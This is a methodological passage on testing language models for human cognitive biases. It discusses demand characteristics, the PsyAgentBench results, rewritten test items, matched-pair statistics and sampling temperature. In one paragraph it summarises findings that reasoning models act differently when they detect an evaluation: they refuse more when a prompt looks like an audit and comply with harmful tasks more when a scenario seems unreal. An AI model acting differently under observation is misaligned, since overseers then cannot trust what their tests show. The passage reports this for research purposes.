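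But the traces that mentioned research led to the predicted answer 80.7% of the time, and the other traces did so 81.7% of the time. The 95% interval for the difference was −6.8 to +4.7 points, so mentioning research made no visible difference to the model's choices. Recognition could still have had an effect, because a model can be influenced by something it never mentions in its trace. Bao and Srikumar also could not tell whether the model was recalling work on these illusions or just writing in the style of a psychology answer.

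### Naming the experiment in the prompt

Bose's benchmark, PsyAgentBench, runs each paradigm in two conditions. In the named condition, the system prompt makes the cue as strong as possible by stating the paradigm. In the blind condition, the same task appears as routine work. Each condition uses either textbook or invented content. In the invented version of Asch's conformity experiment, for example, the model matches strings of symbols instead of lines, and in the invented framing problem, a logistics failure replaces the disease.

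The system prompt also gives the model no persona, a warm and cooperative one, or a sceptical one that is comfortable disagreeing with others. This makes twelve combinations for each paradigm. Bose ran every combination 20 times on 8 to 12 items at a temperature of 0.7, and released 41,904 trials. Three models took the conformity test, but only gpt-oss-120B took the other tests, so most of the results describe a single model. The results come from a preprint by one independent researcher, and no other group appears to have repeated them.

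The table gives the results for gpt-oss-120B without a persona. Framing is the share of sure choices in the gains version minus the share in the losses version. Sunk cost is the increase in the share of runs that continue a failing project when the prompt mentions money already spent on it.

| Measure | Blind, textbook | Blind, invented | Named, textbook | Named, invented | Human figure used by Bose |
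|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity to a wrong majority | 0% | 0% | 83.3% | 39.2% | about 37% |
| Framing effect | 0.020 | 0.019 | 0.619 | 0.787 | about 0.50 |
| Anchoring index | 0.000 | 0.951 | 0.000 | 1.010 | about 0.49 |
| Sunk-cost effect | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | about 0.35 |

Whether gpt-oss-120B conformed depended on the label. In the blind condition, it ignored the scripted speakers, who all gave the same wrong answer. In the named condition, it followed them in five runs out of six on the textbook task, more than twice as often as people do. When it conformed, it stated the correct answer before giving the group's, so it had not misjudged the lines. In one response, it wrote that it was following the group although the correct line was 15 units long. The two Llama models' conformity rates stayed below 1% in every condition without a persona, so the label does not affect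 all models.

The label mattered just as much for framing. Without it, gpt-oss-120B chose the sure option almost every time in both versions of the disease problem, so the test could have missed a small effect of wording. With the label, the model chose the sure option in 99.4% of runs on the gains version but only 37.5% on the losses version. All of the visible effect therefore came from a change in its answers to the losses version, which describes the outcomes as deaths.

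The framing effect was even larger on invented content than on the textbook problem. If the model had been reproducing the published percentages, the textbook problem should have shown the larger effect, so Bose rules that explanation out. He does not rule out the possibility that the model has learned a more general pattern, that people in framing experiments gamble when the options are losses, and reproduces it on any suitable content. We also don't know whether novelty caused the increase. Each type of content had only one scenario, and a story about logistics may differ from one about a disease in ways unrelated to familiarity.

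Anchoring followed a different pattern, and the label added very little. When the model could recall the fact in question, the median index was exactly 0.000 with every persona, named or blind. For invented quantities, the index ranged from 0.90 to 1.01, so the model more or less returned the anchor. Whether that is an error when the anchor is the only number available is a separate question.

The sunk-cost effect did not appear under any condition. It was exactly zero in nine of the twelve combinations and at most 0.019 in size in the other three. But the test was easy, because the vignettes stated that continuing had poor prospects and that abandoning the project was more cost-effective. A model that acted on these two statements would score zero. People tempted to continue a real project have to judge its prospects for themselves.

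The personas make it hard to treat any of these numbers as a general level of suggestibility. The sceptical persona eliminated conformity in all three models but lowered anchoring only slightly. In the named framing test it reversed the effect, to −0.319 on the disease problem and −0.456 on invented content. Bose had planned to summarise each paradigm in a single replication score, but after seeing the data he reported a profile for each paradigm instead, because the score hid these differences. That was probably the right decision, but it means he did not fix the presentation of the results in advance.

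### Refusals and other failures of transfer

In the minimal-group experiment, the researcher sorts people into groups on a trivial basis, such as whether they prefer paintings by Klee or Kandinsky, and asks them to divide points between the groups. People tend to give more to their own. Bose found that gpt-oss-120B often declined to divide the points at all. Its refusal rate ranged from 0% to 23.8%, depending on the condition:

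| Condition | Cooperative persona | No persona | Sceptical persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind, textbook groups | 0.0% | 14.4% | 3.1% |
| Named, textbook groups | 2.5% | 23.8% | 1.9% |
| Blind, invented groups | 1.9% | 19.4% | 4.4% |
| Named, invented groups | 3.8% | 10.0% | 3.8% |

Without a persona, naming the experiment raised refusals for the textbook groups and lowered them for invented groups created by a coin flip. Bose suggests that the label made it clear that the task with invented groups was a harmless exercise. Each change was only about nine points, and the margin of error on a single rate is up to seven, so the difference in direction is less certain than the effect of the personas.

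Refusals are missing data, and what matters is whether the missing answers would have resembled the others. A favouritism index of 1 means that the model gives every point to its own group, and −1 means that it gives every point to the other. Suppose the runs that answered average 0.23, which is in the range Bose reports for the textbook groups in the named condition. With 23.8% of runs refusing, the average over all runs could lie anywhere between

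$$0.762 \times 0.23 - 0.238 \approx -0.06 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.762 \times 0.23 + 0.238 \approx 0.41$$

With the cooperative persona, 2.5% of runs were refused, and the same calculation gives a range of only 0.20 to 0.25. The two conditions could show identical favouritism even though we learn very little from one of them. The limits of these ranges are extreme, since the refused runs would probably not all have gone the same way. But a model that refuses the task as discriminatory might well have divided the points evenly, in which case the published index is too high. Researchers should therefore report the refusal rate for each condition next to the effect. Bose's script at first counted refusals as unreadable answers, because it looked for straight apostrophes and the model wrote curly ones.

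He calls this problem safety selection, because safety training determines which answers the researcher sees. He ran two more paradigms in full but left them out of the main results because they had failed to transfer in other ways. The total of 41,904 trials includes theirs.

One experiment tested reciprocity. Another agent either did the model a favour or did not, and then made a burdensome request. The cooperative persona agreed every time and the sceptical persona almost never, with or without the favour. Because the persona determined the response, the favour could not change it, and the experiment measured the persona instead of reciprocity. Bose calls this persona dominance. Without a persona, the favour raised compliance in one condition and lowered it in another.

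The other was a test of false consensus, people's tendency to overestimate how many others share their preferences. Scoring it requires the true share, which Bose took from repeated runs of the same model. If 95 of 100 runs prefer tea to coffee, and each run sensibly estimates that 65% of others would agree, the estimates are scored as 30 points too low because they are compared with copies of the model rather than with other people. Every condition in Bose's data showed an underestimate, by 3.8 to 18.5 points, the opposite of the human effect. He calls this population collapse and proposes comparing the estimates with an outside population. The same problem affects any test whose score depends on how varied the respondents are.

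### Recognition or obedience

The prompt told gpt-oss-120B that the task was a replication of the Asch *conformity* experiment, so the conformity result doesn't show that the model recognised the experiment and played the participant. Even a model that knew nothing about Asch could take the word "conformity" as an instruction to conform. Bose acknowledges this, and claims only that the effect appears when the prompt names the paradigm and disappears when it doesn't.

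The blind results count against the idea that the model recognises the experiment and conforms as a result. A line-matching task in which everyone else gives the same absurd answer is among the most recognisable psychology experiments, yet gpt-oss-120B never conformed in the textbook version without the label. Either it did not identify the experiment, or it did and answered correctly anyway. In Corneille and Lush's terms, it may have been aware of the experiment without any tendency to comply.

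Simple obedience does not explain all the results either. If gpt-oss-120B acted out whatever effect the prompt named, it should have shown some anchoring on known facts and some sunk-cost bias in the named condition, but it showed neither. The wording of the labels may be part of the reason. Saying that someone is taking part in a replication suggests a role to play, whereas the anchoring prompt described a study of anchoring *bias*, which could equally be read as a warning.

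The reversed framing effect is harder to explain as obedience. The sceptical persona had almost no effect on the framing score for the disease problem in the blind condition (0.037), but in the named condition the model's choices reversed the textbook pattern. This resembles the behaviour of a participant who knows the hypothesis and works against it, which Corneille and Lush call reactance. It would require the model to use information about the textbook result. The persona could instead have changed the model's willingness to gamble in a way that depended on the label, and one scenario for each type of content is not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

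Giving the experiment a wrong label would separate some of these explanations. If the prompt presented the line task as a study of anchoring, gpt-oss-120B should still conform if it goes along with the majority whenever it is told that it is in a psychology experiment. The effect should vanish if the model was responding to the word "conformity". A label that mentions Solomon Asch but not conformity would also help, because only a model that has information about his experiment could use it. Bose calls the wrong-label test an obvious next step but has not run it. Until someone does, the safer reading of the 83.3% is that the model was following a suggestive instruction. Salecha and colleagues provide better evidence that models can infer what a test is measuring without being told.

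For many practical purposes, the blind condition matters more. People who ask a model to assess a loan application don't tell it that they are studying anchoring, so an effect that appears only when the model is told this is weak evidence of how it handles loans.

A blind prompt may still look like a test. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to detect that it is being evaluated, whether or not it can identify the particular experiment. According to Bose's summary of recent work, reasoning models that detect such situations refuse more when a prompt looks like an audit and comply more when it looks hypothetical. They carry out harmful tasks up to twice as often when they recognise the scenario as unreal. This work concerns safety tests, and the size and direction of the effects may not carry over to bias experiments. It does show that removing the experiment's name is not enough to make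 a model behave as it would in ordinary use.

Blind prompts can also introduce errors. *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (2023) points out that a model may fill in details that the prompt leaves out, and that these assumptions can change with the treatment. For example, a researcher might ask GPT-4 whether a customer would buy a drink, and change the price in each prompt. The model could take a high price to mean that the drink is better or that the customer is in an airport. Its answers would then reflect the assumed quality or place as well as the price. Stating such details in every prompt can reduce this problem, but each added detail makes the vignette look more like an experiment.

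Orne believed that no one could remove demand characteristics entirely, and proposed measuring them instead. In his pre-experimental inquiry, people read the full procedure without taking part, say what they think the hypothesis is, and describe how they would have behaved. If their descriptions match the behaviour of the real participants, the cues alone may explain the effect. Orne had to use different people for the two tasks, but a researcher can use the same model in two separate conversations, asking it to predict the result in one and to answer the vignette in the other. If the model can't predict the result from the blind prompt, it is less likely to have been acting it out. If it can, it may or may not have been acting, because a model may know what people do in an experiment and also have the same tendency itself.

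Asking the model afterwards whether it recognised the experiment is less reliable. Orne described a "pact of ignorance" between experimenters who want naive participants and participants who don't want their data discarded. Corneille and Lush cite a study in which the researchers told participants the hypothesis at the start, and none admitted knowing it at the end. A model has no data to protect, but post-training can favour agreeable answers, so a question such as "You didn't recognise this, did you?" may produce the same denial. Researchers can at least avoid suggesting an answer by copying the conversation up to the point before the model responds to the task, then asking an open question there about what the task is for.

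## Rewritten and newly made test items

Researchers usually address contamination by rewriting the test item. If they change the names and prices of the objects in the bat-and-ball problem, the exact text is almost certainly not in the model's training data, so the model has to work out an answer or reuse one from a similar problem. But the rewritten item is also a different test, so the meaning of a result depends on what the rewrite changed.

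### Two kinds of change

A surface variant changes the names, numbers or setting of a test item but keeps its logical structure, so the right answer is worked out the same way. A meaning variant looks almost the same as the original, but its right or expected answer is different. The table below shows why researchers need both. It gives the answers that four ways of responding would produce on the bat-and-ball problem, on a surface variant from *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2022), and on a meaning variant that states the price of the bat.

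| Item | Reciting the published answer | Subtracting one sum from the other | Using the formula (total − difference) ÷ 2 | Solving the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical: 1.10 dollars together, the bat costs 1.00 more | 5 cents | 10 cents | 5 cents | 5 cents |
| Surface variant: a potato and a camera cost 1.40 dollars together, the potato costs 1.00 more | 5 cents | 40 cents | 20 cents | 20 cents |
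| Meaning variant: 1.10 dollars together, the bat costs 1.00 | 5 cents | 10 cents | 5 cents | 10 cents |

Three of the four methods give the right answer on the canonical item. A model that recites "five cents" fails the surface variant, but one that has learned the formula still passes. A model that relies on the formula fails the meaning variant, but one that always subtracts gets it right by luck.

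We can't infer much about contamination from a wrong answer on a surface variant until we know how the model did on the original. If it solved the original but missed the variant, its success probably depended on the published wording. If it missed both, the error is at least not confined to one famous text. On a meaning variant, we should look for the old answer, because it would fit only the original question. Binz and Schulz saw this when GPT-3 answered "ten cents" to a version of the bat-and-ball problem in which the bat cost more than itself.

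People also fail meaning variants. "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" is a meaning variant of a question about Noah, and about half the participants in the original study of such questions gave the tempting answer. A model that overlooks a changed word may therefore be making a mistake that people make too. To judge whether the model differs from people, a researcher needs to know how often people overlook the same word.

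### New items with the old trap

Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski made 50 new versions of each of the three problems in the Cognitive Reflection Test. A program generated the versions of the bat-and-ball problem and of a problem about machines making widgets. Research assistants who did not know the hypothesis wrote the versions of the third problem, in which something doubles in size every day. The researchers ran OpenAI's models at temperature 0 and sorted the answers by hand as correct, intuitive but wrong, or other. They also gave the new items to 500 people and dropped 45 who admitted using a language model or another outside resource.

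| Respondent | Correct | Intuitive error | Other error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (davinci-003) | 5% | 80% | 15% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 26% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 4% |
| People | 38% | 55% | 7% |

GPT-3 made the same kind of error as people, and more often, even though the numbers were new. This is good evidence that GPT-3 had a general tendency to give the intuitive wrong answer to problems of this form, whatever the cause. The human data make the result more convincing because the new test was about as hard as the old one: 38% of people's answers were correct, compared with 41% in Frederick's original study. This was true although the program had produced some silly items, such as a potato that costs more than a camera.

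A whole type of item can give a misleading score, as happened with the smaller versions of GPT-3. Two of them, babbage and curie, answered 15% of the items correctly, and all but one of their correct answers were to the widget problems. In one such problem, seven people take seven hours to tailor seven jackets, and the model must say how long four people take to tailor four jackets. The answer is seven hours, so a model can get it right by repeating the number that appears most often in the question. These models tended to do that on every kind of task.

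GPT-4's success is harder to interpret. It usually wrote out its working, but its score did not depend mainly on this. When Hagendorff and colleagues told it to give the shortest possible answer without explanation, it still got 88% right and made the intuitive error only 10% of the time. They compare this performance to the well-developed intuition of someone who has seen similar problems before.

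Another of their experiments shows how easily a model can acquire such an intuition. They gave GPT-3 (davinci-003) solved examples of the same type before each question. Its accuracy rose from 2% to 92% on the widget problems after two examples, from 12% to 92% on the doubling problems after seven, and from 0% to about 78% on the bat-and-ball type after thirty. GPT-3 probably picked up a rule for each type: repeat the stated duration, subtract one day, or apply the formula in the table above. Two examples are unlikely to have made it more reflective. GPT-4 could have learned the same rules from published solutions during training.

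A serious objection to surface variants in general is that they remove the familiar text but keep the underlying structure of the test, including how to solve it. A high score on 150 new items shows that a model has learned more than one answer, but not whether it has learned to check its first impressions or just what to do with this kind of puzzle.

Meaning variants can help to separate the two. A companion paper, *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models*, reports a test in which the researchers removed the phrase that makes the intuitive answer wrong. GPT-3 then answered 100% of the bat-and-ball items and 98% of the doubling items correctly. But without "more than", subtraction gives the right answer to the bat-and-ball items, so a model that always subtracts would also score 100% on them. The result therefore shows little more than that GPT-3 could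 do the arithmetic. The same test would be far more informative on GPT-4, because a model that relied on the formula for the original items would get the easier ones wrong.

Some evidence also suggests that GPT-4 had learned more than formulas. The researchers wrote 50 semantic illusions, which are questions with a false premise, like the one about Moses. One asks where on a whale's body its gills are. According to the companion paper, GPT-3 accepted the false premise in 72% of them, although it answered every separate question about the relevant facts correctly. GPT-4 accepted it in only 8%. The illusions have little in common apart from the false premise, so no formula would solve them all. GPT-4 may have learned to look out for false premises, but that is a useful general habit and close to what the test is meant to measure. All these models date from 2023 or earlier, so the percentages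 are out of date, but the problem of interpretation also applies to a newer model that scores 100%.

### Replacing Linda

The Linda problem is harder to rewrite than an arithmetic problem because the error depends on the problem's content. "Feminist" fits Linda's description and "bank teller" doesn't, so "feminist bank teller" sounds more plausible than "bank teller" alone. A rewrite with two nested options but without this contrast has the same logic but no longer tempts the reader to make the error.

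The item that Suri and colleagues (2024) wrote to replace the Linda problem has this weakness. They replaced the problem because it was probably in the training data, and gave the new item to GPT-3.5 and to people. It describes a woman with long hair and a colourful coat reading in the corner of a café, and asks whether she is more likely to be an artist or an artist who likes to read. People chose the correct option more often than the model did. *Meaningless is better* (Chadimová, Jurášek and Kliegr, 2024) reproduces the item and summarises the results.

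Both parts of the conjunction fit this description, which almost implies the second. If there is a 20% chance that the woman is an artist, and 95% of artists who read in cafés like reading, then there is a 19% chance that she is an artist who likes reading. Choosing the conjunction is still an error, but the two probabilities differ by only one percentage point. A respondent may also think the question is whether the woman likes reading. When Chadimová and colleagues gave the same prompt to four models 20 times each, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B chose the conjunction every time. GPT-4 explained that a woman reading in a café presumably likes to read. This is a mistake about probability, but it may not be the same mistake that people make about Linda.

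Another way to test for dependence on the famous wording is to use the Linda problem as a worked example. Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *A Peek into Token Bias*, gave nine models 500 new conjunction problems, each preceded by one example. In one condition the example was the Linda problem, and in the other it was a similar problem about a man called Bob. They define token bias as a shift in a model's answers, in a predictable direction, when the wording changes but the logic stays the same. If the models learned the logic from the example, they should have done equally well in both conditions.

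### Testing matched pairs

Each of the 500 problems appears in both conditions, so the results can be compared in pairs. This is better than comparing two separate sets of problems, because a hard problem is equally hard in both conditions. The test uses only the pairs in which the model is right in one condition and wrong in the other, since the remaining pairs give no information about which example works better.

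Let *n*₁₂ be the number of pairs in which the model is right only with the original wording, and *n*₂₁ the number in which it is right only with the variant. If the change of wording makes no difference, each of these pairs is equally likely to fall either way, like a coin toss. In *n*₁₂ + *n*₂₁ tosses, the expected number of heads is half the total, and the standard deviation is half the square root of the total. The number of standard deviations between the result and an even split is therefore

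$$z = \frac{n_{12} - \tfrac{1}{2}(n_{12} + n_{21})}{\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{n_{12} + n_{21}}} = \frac{n_{12} - n_{21}}{\sqrt{n_{12} + n_{21}}}$$

This is McNemar's test. (Jiang and colleagues subtract in the other order, so their values have the opposite sign.) Suppose a researcher tests a model on 100 invented pairs, and it is right only on the original in 18 and only on the variant in 6. Then

$$z = \frac{18 - 6}{\sqrt{18 + 6}} = \frac{12}{\sqrt{24}} \approx 2.45$$

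A fair coin tossed 24 times comes up heads at least 18 times in only about 1.1% of cases, so chance is a poor explanation of the difference. The results of the other 76 pairs change neither *z* nor the model's 12-point drop in accuracy on the variants. Researchers should report this drop together with *z*, because with 10,000 pairs, a split of 660 to 540 gives a *z* of about 3.5 but a drop of only 1.2 points.

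Jiang and colleagues ran the test on the nine models, with and without an instruction to think step by step. Sixteen of the 18 results were significant after correction for multiple tests. Llama 3 70B answered correctly only after the Linda example in 253 pairs and only after the Bob example in 18, so its accuracy was 47 points lower with Bob. For GPT-4 Turbo the split was 110 to 13, a drop of 19 points. GPT-4o did about equally well with either example when it answered directly (14 to 18), but its accuracy was about 8 points lower with Bob when it reasoned step by step (64 to 22).

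They conclude that the models have a strong bias towards the name "Linda". Their experiment can't show that, because the example about Bob changes much more than the name. Bob is an environmentalist who cycles and volunteers at park clean-ups, and the options are that he works for a renewable energy company or that he does so and also belongs to an environmental group. As in the café, both parts fit the description. The order of the options differs too, with the conjunction first in Bob's problem and second in Linda's. It is also second in the templates for four of the five types of test problem. Unless the researchers shuffled the options afterwards, a model that just copied the position of the answer in the example would usually be right when given the Linda example and wrong when given the Bob example.

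The number of pairs is also misleading, because there were 500 test problems but only one rewritten example. A large *z* shows that the drop would probably recur with 500 other problems, but not that it would recur with an example about Carol or Dave. Testing the effect of the name would require changing the name alone, and testing the effect of wording in general would require many rewritten examples.

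In another experiment, Jiang and colleagues changed the detail that makes the conjunction tempting. One problem describes Kai, a community leader of Pacific Islander descent who wants to preserve his cultural heritage. In the original conjunction, he works in law enforcement and takes part in cultural preservation organisations. In the altered version, he works in law enforcement and learns to play the ukulele, which is meant to be irrelevant to his description, although the instrument is associated with Hawaii. Without examples or extra instructions, GPT-4 Turbo answered only the altered version correctly in 357 of 400 pairs, and only the original correctly in 7.

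The paper presents the drop in errors as evidence against genuine reasoning, and a perfect reasoner would indeed be unaffected by the ukulele. But Tversky and Kahneman's explanation of the human error also predicts the drop. If people judge probability by resemblance, they should make fewer errors when the added detail no longer resembles the person. We would expect the same of a model with the human bias, so the result tells us little about memorised text. A rewrite that removes the cause of a bias is useful as a control, but it is not the kind of surface variant needed to test for contamination.

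Jiang and colleagues replaced famous names with ordinary ones in 100 conjunction problems, changing Taylor Swift to Lauren, for example. Only 19 of the 54 tests in their full results are significant, although they write that the results reject the null hypothesis throughout.

### Replacing the suggestive words

Chadimová and colleagues went further and replaced the suggestive words in the café item with meaningless strings. The woman became X, her coat became "a214s", and the options became "X is b321" and "X is b321 who likes to 4l5i". The prompt ended with notes defining b321 as an occupation possibly linked to one of X's properties and 4l5i as a hobby possibly linked to what X was doing. One version also included neutral descriptions, such as "a property describing their hair". The table gives the number of correct answers.

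| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 (in Copilot) | Gemini | Llama 2 70B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Café item in ordinary words | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 80 |
| Strings with neutral descriptions | 3 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 13 of 40 |
| Strings without descriptions | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 14 of 40 |

The totals improved from 0% to about a third, and the researchers conclude that the strings reduce the bias. But the two versions had opposite effects on GPT-4 and Gemini, so the similar totals are a coincidence. The total for ordinary words also counts as wrong 19 runs in which Gemini declined to choose. Random guessing would get 20 of 40 right on average, more than the models got with either version.

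Llama 2 still chose the conjunction in all 20 runs with strings, although the prompt contained hardly anything for X to resemble. When Gemini chose the conjunction, its stated reason was that the extra string suggested a more specific detail and so a more likely possibility. These models may have tended to choose the longer or more specific option regardless of its content, which would also produce a "conjunction fallacy" on the café item. We can't tell how much of the error on that item came from this tendency, because the notes about possible links may also have pushed the models towards the conjunction.

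Two models trained to reason before they answer did much better on the café item in its ordinary wording. OpenAI's o3-mini was right in 6 of 10 runs, and Gemini 2 Flash Thinking in all 10. Ten runs of one item can't establish a general success rate, but the results are a reason not to assume that later models would also score zero.

### Changing one word and the meaning with it

In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) reworded 30 short moral scenarios to change their meaning. In one original, a person cuts the beard off a local elder to shame him, while in the reworded version the person does so to *shave* him. The researchers randomly assigned 374 people to rate either the original or the reworded scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Four models rated both sets, with ten runs of each query. One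 was Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B further trained on about ten million human responses from 160 psychology experiments.

Changing one letter in the beard scenario raised people's average rating from −2.94 to 0.48, but raised GPT-4o-mini's only from −3.90 to −3.82. People approved of a campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners (2.60) and disapproved of one to release *rightfully* convicted prisoners (−1.35), but GPT-4o-mini rated the two campaigns 3.86 and 3.81. The next table covers all 30 scenarios.

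| Respondent | Average change in rating | Correlation with people, originals | Correlation with people, variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.20 | | |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.42 | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.18 | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| Centaur | 1.25 | 0.99 | 0.61 |

People and models agreed almost perfectly on the original items but much less on the variants, a drop that a study using only the originals would have missed. Schröder and colleagues take this as evidence that models generalise from similar wording rather than similar meaning. They also report a similar result in theory-of-mind tests, where models failed to account for a change that made the containers in the story transparent.

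The researchers told both people and models that surprising words were not mistakes, so that the models would not read "shave" as a typing error and correct it. Some of the variants are very strange. In one, a person closes the elevator door on an elderly mosquito, and in another, someone removes pepperoni pizza from a dead body. People disagreed about these scenarios much more than about most of the originals, so an average near zero may combine several different readings. Other variants barely changed people's judgment. Driving a second out of one's way for a friend scored 3.01, compared with 3.14 for driving an hour.

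Results also varied widely among the models. Llama and Centaur responded to the changes more than the two GPT models did, and the correlation between their ratings of originals and variants did not differ significantly from the human correlation. The "language models" in the title are these four, which were not the most capable even in 2025.

These items tested moral judgments, but the method would also work for bias experiments. If a researcher changes the 400 certain deaths in the disease-framing problem to 200, the certain option becomes much better, because the gamble still leads to 400 deaths on average. A model that weighs the outcomes should now choose the certain option, but one that has learned that people gamble when the options are described in terms of deaths may still gamble.

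### Generating items by the thousand

Writing variants by hand is slow, and a single scenario may have its own peculiarities. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) built a generator to produce variants in bulk. For each of 30 biases, they wrote a pair of templates, usually a control and a treatment, which differ only in the part that should cause the bias. They then had GPT-4o write 200 scenarios in which a manager makes a decision, eight for each of 25 industries. The generator filled the gaps in the templates five times for each combination of bias and scenario, producing 30,000 tests.

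In the anchoring test, for example, the respondent is a marketing manager at a telecommunications company who has to allocate a budget for promoting a new service. In the control version, the manager chooses a percentage from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. In the treatment version, the manager first answers whether they intend to allocate more than 87%. GPT-4o supplied the company and the task, and a separate program supplied the 87% figure. When the same gap appears in both templates, the generator copies the text from one to the other so that both versions have the same scenario.

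The researchers score each test on a scale from −1 to 1:

$$m = \frac{k\,\bigl(|a_1 - y_1| - |a_2 - y_2|\bigr)}{\max\bigl(|a_1 - y_1|,\ |a_2 - y_2|\bigr)}$$

Here *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the answers to the two templates, *y*₁ and *y*₂ are reference points on the answer scale, and *k* is +1 or −1 and sets the direction that counts as positive. In most of the tests, the formula reduces to *k*(*a*₁ − *a*₂) divided by the larger answer. Suppose a model allocates 40% in the control and 60% after the question about 87%. (These answers are invented.) With *k* = −1, so that a move towards the high anchor counts as positive, the score is

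$$m = \frac{-1 \times (40 - 60)}{60} \approx 0.33$$

The score divides the shift by the larger answer, so equal shifts can get very different scores. A shift from 80% to 90% scores 0.11, but a shift from 0% to 10% scores 1, the maximum. The average anchoring score of 0.39 across the 20 models therefore cannot be converted into percentage points, and it is not comparable with the anchoring index of 0.36 from the wheel-of-fortune experiment.

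Malberg and colleagues found each of the 30 biases in at least some of the models, which ranged from Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-4o. Most of the average scores were in the direction of the human bias. The researchers also ranked the models by their average absolute score. For comparison, they included a program that chose its answers at random. Its signed scores averaged about zero, but its average absolute score was 0.54, higher than any model's (0.32 to 0.41). Random variation evidently increases this measure, so a model can rank as more biased just because its answers are less consistent.

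They mostly checked the text of the items. They read 300 tests and found three with flaws that could affect the logic, and they used a program to confirm that the gap-fillers followed rules such as leaving out numbers. These checks show that the generator works as designed, but not that people would exhibit the biases on these items. Without human answers, we can't say whether a score of 0.39 is high. A manager might also reasonably treat the question about 87% as a hint about what the company expects.

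### What a sound variant needs

The problems with these studies suggest four requirements for a sound variant. It should keep the structure of the original, including both the logical relation between the options and whatever makes the wrong answer tempting. It should be about as difficult as the original in reading and arithmetic. It should be one of several variants in different settings, so that no single story determines the result. Finally, people should have answered it recently in exactly the same wording. The table compares the studies on all of these requirements except difficulty, which researchers can judge only with the help of the human data.

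| Study | Structure | Range of items | Human data on the same wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hagendorff and colleagues | Kept | 50 of each type | 455 people |
| Suri and colleagues' café item | Options still nested, but both parts fit the description | One scenario | Yes |
| Jiang and colleagues, Linda to Bob | Both parts fit the description, and the option order is reversed | One rewritten example, 500 test problems | None reported |
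| Chadimová and colleagues, meaningless strings | Description almost entirely removed | One scenario | None reported |
| Schröder and colleagues | Meaning changed on purpose | 30 scenarios | 374 people |
| Malberg and colleagues | Written anew for each bias | 200 scenarios | None reported |

Human data matter so much because a rewrite can weaken an effect in people too. They do far better on the bat-and-ball problem when the prices are less round, for example. Suppose 85% of people and 85% of a model's runs show the conjunction fallacy on the Linda problem, but only 30% of the model's runs show it on a new version. It is tempting to attribute the whole drop of 55 points to memorised text. If people's errors on the new version also fall, to 60%, then 25 points of the drop could come from the item itself, and only the remaining 30 need another explanation:

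$$(85 - 30) - (85 - 60) = 30$$

Even this comparison is rough. Error rates near 0% or 100% have little room to fall or rise, and the 85% for people was measured before anyone had read about the Linda problem. Giving both versions to a new sample of people is better.

No rewrite is ever quite the same task, since changing Linda into anyone else changes what the reader associates with her. This is the main reason to use several scenarios. If a model shows the bias in 18 of 20 scenarios that produce it in people, the peculiarities of any one scenario hardly matter. If it shows the bias in 9 of them, the researcher should report the spread and look for what the 9 have in common. Bose's invented framing problem used a single story about logistics, so it could not support either kind of conclusion.

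Surface variants don't answer the objection about abstract scripts, because twenty of them can all share the same script. To address it, a researcher can mix in versions where the script gives the wrong answer. In a version of the Linda problem, the options might be that she is a bank teller, or that she is a social worker who is active in the feminist movement. The second option is longer and fits her better, but it isn't a special case of the first, so it may well be more probable. A model that has learned to reject the detailed option in puzzles about people like Linda would choose the bank teller, while a model that uses the conjunction rule correctly would not apply it to these options.

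New items also stop being new once they are published, because later models may be trained on them. Hagendorff and colleagues put all 200 of their tasks online. Malberg and colleagues published their 30,000 tests with a request that nobody train models on them, but programs that collect text from the web may still pick them up. A generator can always make more items, and Jiang and colleagues point out that items made on demand can't already be in any training data, though the generator's templates can be. Jiang and colleagues also made some of their problems by showing GPT-4 the Linda problem and asking for another example, so those problems have new wording but a very familiar structure.

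As a precaution, researchers can divide the items at random before publication, release one half and keep the other private. The two halves should be equally hard for any model that has seen neither. If a later model does clearly better on the released half, or makes the well-known human errors more often there, it has probably seen those items, and the size of the gap estimates how much this has distorted its scores on them. Researchers have to run the private half without disclosing it, which is difficult with a commercial model whose provider may keep the prompts.

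## Prompt wording, run settings and the counting of evidence

A researcher who has written a sound new item still has to choose an instruction, a language, a temperature, a model version and a rule for reading the answers. Someone taking a test on paper would give the same answer whether or not the question began on a new line, but a model might not. Yet researchers usually report only one complete set of these choices, called a specification.

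### Why small changes can move a score

Because a model conditions on all the preceding text, an extra line break or a different greeting changes its token probabilities at least slightly. The effect on the score depends on how close the options' probabilities were. Suppose a model gives probability 0.51 to the sure option in the disease-framing problem and 0.49 to the gamble, and a change of format reverses these figures. The share of runs that choose the sure option then falls from 51% to 49% at temperature 1, and from 100% to 0% at temperature 0.

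Temperature can also create or hide an effect when the score compares two conditions. The table gives the framing effect, in percentage points, for two invented models that answer with a single token.

| Invented model | Probability of the sure option (gains, losses) | Effect at temperature 1 | Effect at 0.5 | Effect at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.60, 0.45 | 15 | 29 | 100 |
| E | 0.90, 0.60 | 30 | 30 | 0 |

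At temperature 1, Model E seems twice as susceptible to framing as Model D. At temperature 0, Model D shows the largest possible effect and Model E shows none. Neither temperature is the correct one, so a researcher should read the models' answer probabilities where the provider discloses them, or test at several temperatures.

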